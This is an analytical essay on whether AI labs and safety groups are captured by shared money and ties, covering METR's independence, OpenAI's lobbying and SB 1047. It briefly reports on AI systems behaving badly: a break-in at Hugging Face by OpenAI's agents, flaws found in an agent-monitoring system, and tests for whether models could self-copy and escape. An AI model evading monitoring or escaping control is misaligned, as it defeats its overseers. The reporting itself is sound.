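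In 2011, Legg answered questions about AI risk on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI, he replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind had no product to advertise at the time. It did have investors who cared about this risk, and Legg may have wanted to please them, but he had written much the same in his thesis before the company existed.

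Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale, as we would expect if their concern about AI safety was sincere. For years afterwards Google refused to say who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it restrained anyone.

### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a company that funds startups, when he wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman, who now heads OpenAI, first called for governments to regulate it in a second post, where he said that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked several people for reading drafts of that post, especially Dario Amodei, who would later head Anthropic. He also thanked Holden Karnofsky, who would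 soon run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. The foundation spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk privately. He thought it almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made this email and many others public, and in them the founders do seem to have believed in the danger. They also had doubts about each other. In September 2017, during an argument over turning OpenAI into a company, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute control of the technology, and asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence,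 is AI that can do nearly everything people can.)

Open Philanthropy made its three-year grant to OpenAI in March 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, so it was in effect buying influence over safety. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were very close, but the foundation's disclosure of them is some evidence against a covert scheme.

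Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within five days. The dismissal is some evidence against the claim that the safety movement's role is to protect OpenAI. It is weak evidence about how the same people would treat a lab they had a stake in, because by then Moskovitz had invested in a rival lab that Karnofsky's wife had co-founded.

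### Anthropic's first investors

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the rival, Anthropic, in 2021. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* attributes their departure to differences over OpenAI's direction on safety. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive, led the second, of $580 million, in 2022. He was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes that do the most good per dollar and supplies much of the money for AI safety. (He later went to prison for fraud, and the administrators of his bankrupt company sold the Anthropic shares.) For its first two years, Anthropic depended heavily on people who also funded safety groups. Google and Amazon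 invested billions from 2023, and the movement's money became a small part of the total.

Musk and Altman started OpenAI largely because they did not trust Google with DeepMind, and the Amodeis started Anthropic because they did not trust OpenAI's direction. Each time, the founders responded to a race they considered dangerous by adding a competitor that they would run themselves. This fits the bias claim very well but not the invention claim, since people who had made up a danger would have no reason to keep leaving good jobs over it.

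### What the funders own, and what they did about it

Moskovitz is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, mostly through Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). He was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report on how he and Tuna handled this conflict of interest. Early in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

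The transfer removes the couple's private gain but may leave the larger conflict of interest in place. If the nonprofit spends its money on AI safety, the movement's budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because they don't know which nonprofit it is.

The critic Kevin Bass bases the most sweeping version of the capture charge on this stake. In a post on X, Bass (2026) said the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds it, which the couple have not confirmed. He valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He argued that the same money funds the people who warn about AI and the people who test it, and that all of them need Anthropic to survive.

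Bass is right that there is an incentive, but he exaggerates how much the movement depends on Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. On Bass's own figures, the stake was worth only $500 million early in 2025, when the foundation had been funding AI safety for about ten years. The foundation began that funding before the shares existed, so its interest in the subject can't have come from them.

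Moskovitz has also criticised the company he helped to start. In a statement about the listing, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other leading lab should slow down. A shareholder trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to criticise the company that week, but Moskovitz has little to lose by doing so because he no longer owns the shares.

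Tallinn has been in a similar position. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 he signed its open letter asking all labs, including Anthropic, to stop training the most powerful models for six months. He has defended investing in labs as a way to have a voice on safety. Such investments can give him that voice and also make him much richer.

### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began the next day, while more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on AI (Malen, 2026, *Photos*).

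The company, its founders and its staff have promised very large sums to charity, nearly all in shares. The table below uses the listing price to recalculate the estimates that Canelakes collected.

| Source of the money | Approximate value at $83 a share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company has put in 5% of its shares but announced no timetable for giving |
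| Staff pledges | $20 billion | About half of staff take part; many cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Company match | $46 billion | Three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, one for one for newer staff |
| Seven founders' pledges | $112 billion | 80% of their personal shares, with no legal obligation |

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the staff pledges come to about $7.6 million for each person taking part. Shareholders help to pay for the pledges, a cost that Weinberg described before the listing in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, estimated that the founders' shares were worth about $99 billion in October. The listing price implies about $140 billion, a gain of some $40 billion in less than a month. The founders will still have about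 $28 billion between them if they give away the 80% they promised, but nobody can make them do so, because Anthropic's share prospectus described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, and Pollard found that charities in global health and animal welfare were also preparing for donations. Even a small share would transform the field. As a made-up example, if staff gave a tenth of their pledges and matching shares to AI safety, that would be $6.6 billion, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, had already linked the field's next wave of money to AI companies' stock market listings.

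Giving away most of a fortune is credible evidence of generosity once the donor has done it. It is weaker evidence that the donor's company is careful, and it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would take about another $6.6 billion from the causes its staff care about. An engineer who has promised her shares to buy malaria nets may feel worse about delaying a profitable model than one who planned to spend the money on herself, and she has a better excuse for not delaying it.

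### Is METR independent?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the nonprofit at the centre of this dispute, tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control. It is the best-known provider of independent evaluation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk staff.

METR lists its donors by name on its website. They include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs, or ones made at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes,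 had said in an earlier post that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, if they excluded senior decision-makers and came to less than half of its funding.

The change will matter more now that so many Anthropic employees are rich. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, still accepts such gifts and is a good example of an evaluator that depends on a lab's wealth. It discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees' personal holdings and another 6% from OpenAI employees'.

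The fullest case against METR is *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), who concludes that it is not. Some of the argument is about money. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell the use of their models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal. SE Gyges also suspects that $10 million METR received through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, came from Coefficient Giving, whose funders invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof that anyone meant the money for METR.

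METR's donor list shows a more direct link to Anthropic. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Tallinn, the lead investor in Anthropic's first funding round. METR's ban on gifts from lab employees does not cover investors. Still, METR has many other donors with no obvious interest in Anthropic, so the link is far too weak to support Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

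The personal ties are harder to dismiss. SE Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Karnofsky, whose foundation funded the organisation from which METR split off, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Rules for financial auditors would prohibit many such relationships. METR also has ties to OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is married to Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended.

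The media scholar Dave Karpf expects the pay gap between evaluators and lab staff to bias the evaluators, even if none of them starts out biased. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he imagines evaluators sitting beside Anthropic engineers, doing similar work for perhaps a fifth of the salary, and eventually applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Amodei had compared it to bank supervision, but METR has only about 35 employees and lacks a bank supervisor's legal authority, and Anthropic can ask it to leave.

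In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, since those tests had been informal pilots. It also depends on the labs for access, and a lab that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. METR produced 12 of the 15 reports on its list of model evaluations in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models.

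Anthropic agrees with part of this criticism. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it accepts that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

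The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published about Anthropic. METR's *Updates* list a review, dated 20 October 2026, of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their users' or developers' wishes. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review appeared less than a month before the largest share sale in history, when a captured evaluator would have had a strong reason to be lenient. METR also published flaws that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents.

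Under the October access arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require cuts in certain narrow categories, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026). METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, so they need it to be more independent than a critic whose sources they could check.

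### Two readings of the same history

On a charitable reading, the founders started labs because they feared AI. They thought somebody would build it anyway, and that a careful lab with the strongest models could study the dangers and influence its rivals. On a harsher reading, the fear became a founding story that helped profitable firms recruit idealistic engineers and reassure customers, while the firms behaved much like any others. Karpf is close to the second view. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

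The shared founders and money barely help us choose between these readings. In 2010 most of the AI field was uninterested in human-level AI. The few people who expected it in their lifetimes met at the same conferences, and they had reason both to fear it and to want to build it. Anyone starting a lab to build it would have recruited from that group and asked its rich members for money, whether or not the founders stayed sincere about safety.

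Later conduct is more informative. Investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars want a return, and a lab that holds back may lose its funding to one that doesn't, so sincere founders could act like insincere ones. The labs' sincerity therefore has to be judged by what they give up when caution would lose them money. For the safety groups, the main question is whether they treat the firms their funders own more leniently.

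Attacks on OpenAI can't show whether a safety group is independent of Anthropic, because Anthropic's shareholders might welcome them. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, so a cynic could dismiss its work on OpenAI as an attack on a competitor. It is much harder to dismiss criticism of Anthropic, such as METR's October review and some safety groups' attacks on the federal bill that Anthropic drafted in autumn 2026. To take invented numbers, an independent group might have a 60% chance of publishing criticism this sharp, and a captured group that needs to look credible might have a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, and seeing such criticism would raise someone's confidence that the group is independent from 50% to 75%.

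Published criticism doesn't reveal which investigations were never started. A group that hopes for large gifts from Anthropic employees in 2027 may choose to study something other than Anthropic without any donor asking it to. Outsiders could look for this by comparing how often groups with and without such donors criticise the company, but only if more groups disclose their funding as precisely as Transluce does.

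## OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing and the lobbying over the EU AI Act

What a lab asks governments to do is more direct evidence of its motives than the money and friendships that can give people a reason to go easy on it. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. The following week he complained about the EU's AI Act, and in June a journalist revealed that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken it. Critics have used these events to argue both that OpenAI wanted rules to shut out its rivals and that it wanted to avoid rules altogether.

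### What Altman asked the Senate for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. In the record that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, Altman gave three:

1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet.
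3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would check models against those standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for licensing should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for systems on the way to AGI, not for what existing models could do. His written testimony was less demanding. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes it as proposing "licensing or registration requirements", and having to register would be far lighter than having to get permission.

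Altman said, unprompted, that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, a point GeekWire (2023) also emphasised. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't", and said he did not want to stop startups, independent researchers or open-source developers, though they might still need some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, agreed with all of this and named regulatory capture as another danger, in which rules "keep out the little players". Marcus supported a new agency himself, but he raised this objection to licensing within minutes.

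Another of Altman's answers supports his accusers more. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology. Altman saw "benefits and danger", and said one benefit was that governments would have fewer leading developers to watch. This is true, but a leading developer would also want governments to believe it.

Not every large company wanted licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the senators that they didn't need a new agency and should regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. IBM could easily have afforded to comply with a licensing system, so size alone does not make a company want licensing.

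### Why fixed costs favour large firms

The entry-barrier argument starts from the fact that much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers, tests and reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If the fixed cost is F and the company's revenue is R, the burden is

F / R.

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a rule costs $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a lab that brings in $5 billion, but 50% for a startup that brings in $20 million. The same rule could close the startup and barely affect the lab.

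With an exemption for small firms, the startup would pay nothing. A challenger with $500 million in revenue, large enough to lose the exemption, would pay 2% of that revenue. If it needed a $1 billion training run to compete, compliance would add 1% to the cost of the run. Judged on compliance costs alone, the rule Altman described would have done little to protect OpenAI from competitors.

Besides adding to a company's costs, however, a licensing agency can delay or refuse a licence. Stigler's airline regulator kept newcomers out by withholding permission. Under Altman's plan, a startup would need the agency's approval only once it became a serious rival. Developers of open models might not get approval at all. They can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publishing them, so revoking a licence would come too late to matter. An agency might therefore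 refuse to license such models, which would have hurt Meta, the largest company then giving its models away.

The Econlib essay argues that the price of chips and staff already makes it difficult for new firms to enter the market, and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". The essay ignores Altman's proposed exemption for small firms, which weakens its case, but its concern about giving regulators discretion over who gets permission still applies.

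Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly even without regulation. Training such a model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They warned that leading firms might lobby to deter newcomers, but still wanted regulators to impose safety standards, because customers in a concentrated market can't easily leave a bad supplier. They also thought concentration might reduce some dangers, since a lab with fewer rivals has less reason to rush. The tendency towards monopoly makes Altman's proposal suspicious, but it is also an argument for regulating companies like his.

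### The statement on extinction

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its single sentence said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says the group confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

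The table below sorts the first 267 people on the list of 31 May 2023 by the employer they gave. People with posts at both a university and a lab count as lab staff.

| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Google and Google DeepMind | 36 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Anthropic | 10 |
| Microsoft | 2 |
| Inflection AI | 1 |
| Stability AI | 1 |
| None of these | 202 |

About a quarter of these people, 65 of 267, worked at labs or at companies close to them. Most of the others were academics, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the security expert Bruce Schneier. But some people outside the labs had ties to them. Adam D'Angelo sat on OpenAI's board, Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to its president. If those four are counted with the labs, outsiders still make up 74% of the names. The best-known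 people are listed first, so the proportion may differ further down the list.

The Decoder noticed that Meta and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, were missing from the Center for AI Safety's list. A later version includes at least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a marketing director, so Meta's staff did not all share the company's position.

The statement is good evidence against the claim that only people with something to sell believed in the danger. It is very little evidence of why the chief executives signed, because signing cost them nothing and the statement proposed no rule that could have bound them or hurt a rival. An executive with the commercial motives of R Street's "bootlegger" would also have gladly signed it, alongside the many signatories with sincere concerns.

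### What the labs asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act was far more specific. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, sorted AI systems by their use. "High-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or marking exams, would bring heavy duties on documentation, traceability and human oversight. This scheme suited programs built for one purpose, but GPT-3 had many uses, from writing poems to ranking job applicants. EU institutions had to decide whether the duties should fall on the company that built such a system or the one that used it for a high-risk purpose. They were already arguing about this in 2022, but ChatGPT's popularity still surprised EU legislators the following year, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

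Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to learn what OpenAI had told the Commission. Three OpenAI staff met officials in June 2022 and raised the concern that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An official who knew about the meeting complained that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper in which it said GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself" and proposed changes to the draft.

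| Clause in the 2022 drafts | What OpenAI wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4c: developers who forbid high-risk uses escape the high-risk duties, unless they have reason to expect misuse | Replace the exception with a duty to assess misuse periodically and take reasonable steps against it | EU governments kept the exception in their December 2022 text. The final Act has no such article and deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter |
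| Annex III, 1.8.a: systems are high-risk if their text could falsely pass as human | Drop the clause and rely on the duty to label AI content | Parliament left it out in June 2023, and the final Act relies on labelling |
| "Substantial modification": a major change to a system requires a new assessment | Exempt changes made for safety, but reverse any that turn out to cause harm | The final Act exempts changes that the developer planned for in the first assessment, with no general exemption for safety |
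| Annex III, 3 and 4: many systems used in education and hiring are high-risk | Cover systems that make decisions about people or evaluate them, not those that help to draft job adverts or exam questions | Parliament added an exemption for systems with no material effect on decisions, and the final Act has a similar one |

OpenAI got much, but not all, of what it wanted. Every change it sought would have reduced its own compliance costs, and none would have put a new burden on smaller competitors. We would expect this from a company trying to cut its costs. If the aim were to build an entry barrier, a company would have asked for the high-risk label, because it could afford the duties more easily than a startup could.

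Some of OpenAI's arguments were good. Under Article 4c, a developer would have lost its exemption once it had reason to expect misuse, which would have given developers a reason not to look for it. Helping an employer word a job advert is also plainly less dangerous than deciding whom to hire.

OpenAI's replacement for Article 4c would have written periodic assessments and "reasonable mitigation measures" into the law as conditions of the exemption. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, therefore went slightly too far when he told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its precautions but refused to let the EU make them a legal minimum. But the conditions were much weaker than the high-risk duties and closely resembled what OpenAI said it was already doing, so this was the kind of request the bias claim predicts.

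Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to move the strictest duties from the builders of general-purpose systems to the companies that put them to risky uses, and Meta lobbied against the same part of the Act. The US government agreed, and in October 2022 it sent the EU an informal diplomatic document, the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022). A passage reproduced in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) warns that requiring every provider to follow the risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", partly because suppliers may not know how customers use their systems. The US government may already have believed this, or American companies may have persuaded it. Either way, OpenAI was one of several powerful parties taking the same position.

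In London in May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the final bargain

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on developers of foundation models, its name for powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. The developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category, which carried lighter duties than the high-risk one.

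Two European startups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, then persuaded the French and German governments to oppose binding rules on the models themselves. Mistral, which was less than a year old, had help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy instead proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties.

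They got only part of what they wanted. The agreement reached that December requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright, with lighter duties for many open models. A developer whose model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The 2021 draft contained no such duties.

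If the entry-barrier theory were right about this law, established labs would have supported duties on models and newcomers would have opposed them. The newcomers did oppose them, and may well have been right that paperwork would hurt them more than it hurt Google. But the large American companies had spent 2022 resisting such duties too. Large and small developers alike wanted to leave most of the work of complying to their customers.

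OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels fits Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture better than its testimony in Washington, because the documents show that OpenAI acted deliberately and several clauses moved in the direction it wanted. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for Perrigo, said of the clause on human-like text, "They got what they asked for". It is much harder to show that OpenAI caused the change, because Google, Microsoft and the US government were making similar arguments. The final Act also puts real duties on the largest developers, so this was at most weak capture.

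### Altman in 2025, and the code of practice

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before a different committee, whose Republican majority was interested in how the US could beat China. Fortune (2025) reports that he called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasts this with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. He also told the committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models. By then, OpenAI had also opposed California's SB 1047.

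That summer the labs had to decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that applies only to the most powerful models.

| Company | Decision in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Aleph Alpha | Signed the whole code |
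| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |

Signing the code placed little extra burden on companies. The Act binds them whether they sign or not, and signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply. Most of the leading labs had also already published safety policies like the ones the code requires. Whether a company signed is therefore only slight evidence of whether its safety concern is sincere. Meta, which refused, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI's choice is a little more informative, because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected those on copyright and transparency. In 2026, OpenAI was still promising to strengthen its compliance with the Act.

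### Which explanation fits OpenAI best

Sincere but self-serving lobbying explains OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023 fairly well. Altman wanted licences for future models that might help someone make a pathogen, and OpenAI did not want the EU to treat GPT-3 like a system for marking exams. Someone could hold both views without hypocrisy. Altman had also called for regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the idea to promote ChatGPT.

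Others suspect a reputation strategy, in which a company calls for regulation in general to sound responsible but resists each actual rule. OpenAI's conduct in Washington and Brussels supports this view. In Washington, Altman asked for regulation of models that did not yet exist, by an agency that Congress might never create, while the company's objections in Brussels concerned products it was already selling. Altman's reversal in 2025 also came when asking for regulation would no longer have pleased the senators he was addressing.

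The dates don't fit well with a change of mind, though that is also possible. OpenAI wrote its white paper before it released ChatGPT and could have become more worried by the following May, but that would not explain why Altman attacked the Act in the week after his testimony. He could also have changed his mind between 2023 and 2025, as competition with Chinese labs grew. But he had already raised this concern in 2023, when he told the Senate that regulation might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress".

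The theory that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out rivals fits the evidence least well. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a plan that included a licensing body. If OpenAI had been counting on licences to protect it, it would have had good reason to keep campaigning for that plan, and little reason to tell the Senate later that requiring approval before release would be a disaster.

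The reversal is still damaging to Altman. In 2023 he said a model that could help create new biological agents should need a licence. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. That is a lower bar than creating new agents, but the danger he had described was getting nearer when he came out against approval before release.

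## California's SB 1047: who supported and who opposed the 2024 safety bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, or SB 1047. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. An article in Fortune (2024) that July described a common worry that such rules would end up serving OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at everyone else's expense. In 2023 the labs could praise regulation in general terms, but now they had to say in writing whether they wanted a specific bill.

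### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's covered model came under the bill only if the further training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

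The aim was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from a loosely supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers of covered models would have had these duties:

- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety plan explaining how they would test for critical harms.
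- Before release, they had to run the tests, keep records that would let outsiders repeat them, and hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk.
- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions.
- They had to tell the state attorney general about any safety incident within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its safety plan was compared with its competitors' plans.

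The bill also barred labs from silencing or punishing employees, contractors or unpaid advisers who warned the state about a dangerous model, even if the lab had broken no law.

In summer 2024 the bill may not have covered any model in existence. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which opposed the bill, listed three models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. It also cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate the largest models would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the bill would soon have applied to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic expected to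 be covered too.

### Who took which side

| Who | What they are | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lab | Opposed |
| Google | Lab | Opposed unless amended |
| Meta | Lab | Sent a letter of "significant concerns" |
| Anthropic | Lab | "Support if amended" in July; in August, benefits "likely outweigh its costs" |
| Elon Musk | Founder of the lab xAI | Supported |
| Center for AI Safety (through its lobbying arm) and Encode Justice | Safety group and youth campaign | Co-sponsored |
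| Economic Security Project Action | Progressive nonprofit | Co-sponsored |
| Some staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Individual employees | Signed a letter in support |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Startup investors | Opposed |
| CCIA, NetChoice, and the California and US Chambers of Commerce | Trade groups | Asked for a veto |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Open-source developers | Asked for changes |

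OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that it supported the bill's focus on safety but thought only the federal government should regulate the most powerful models. It said that weapons risks are a national security matter, and that the bill might lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but not to requiring labs to write them.

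Meta's deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for developers of open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. ThePrint reported that Google had also written to Wiener with concerns.

Musk's support, which Fortune (2024) covered in late August, is hard to interpret. He had warned about AI for a decade, and the bill would have applied to xAI once its models were large enough. But xAI trailed OpenAI, which Musk was suing, so a law that slowed the leading labs might have benefited him.

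The employees who signed the supporting letter provide better evidence of sincere concern. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* shows that they came from the three labs that were fighting the bill. They had little to gain by publicly contradicting their employers, and any who held shares were backing a law that management said would hurt the business. Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). The bill's whistleblower protections were the part that most directly helped such people. Existing law mainly covered those who reported violations of state law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), and legislators widened the bill's protections after an Assembly committee recommended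 doing so in June 2024.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

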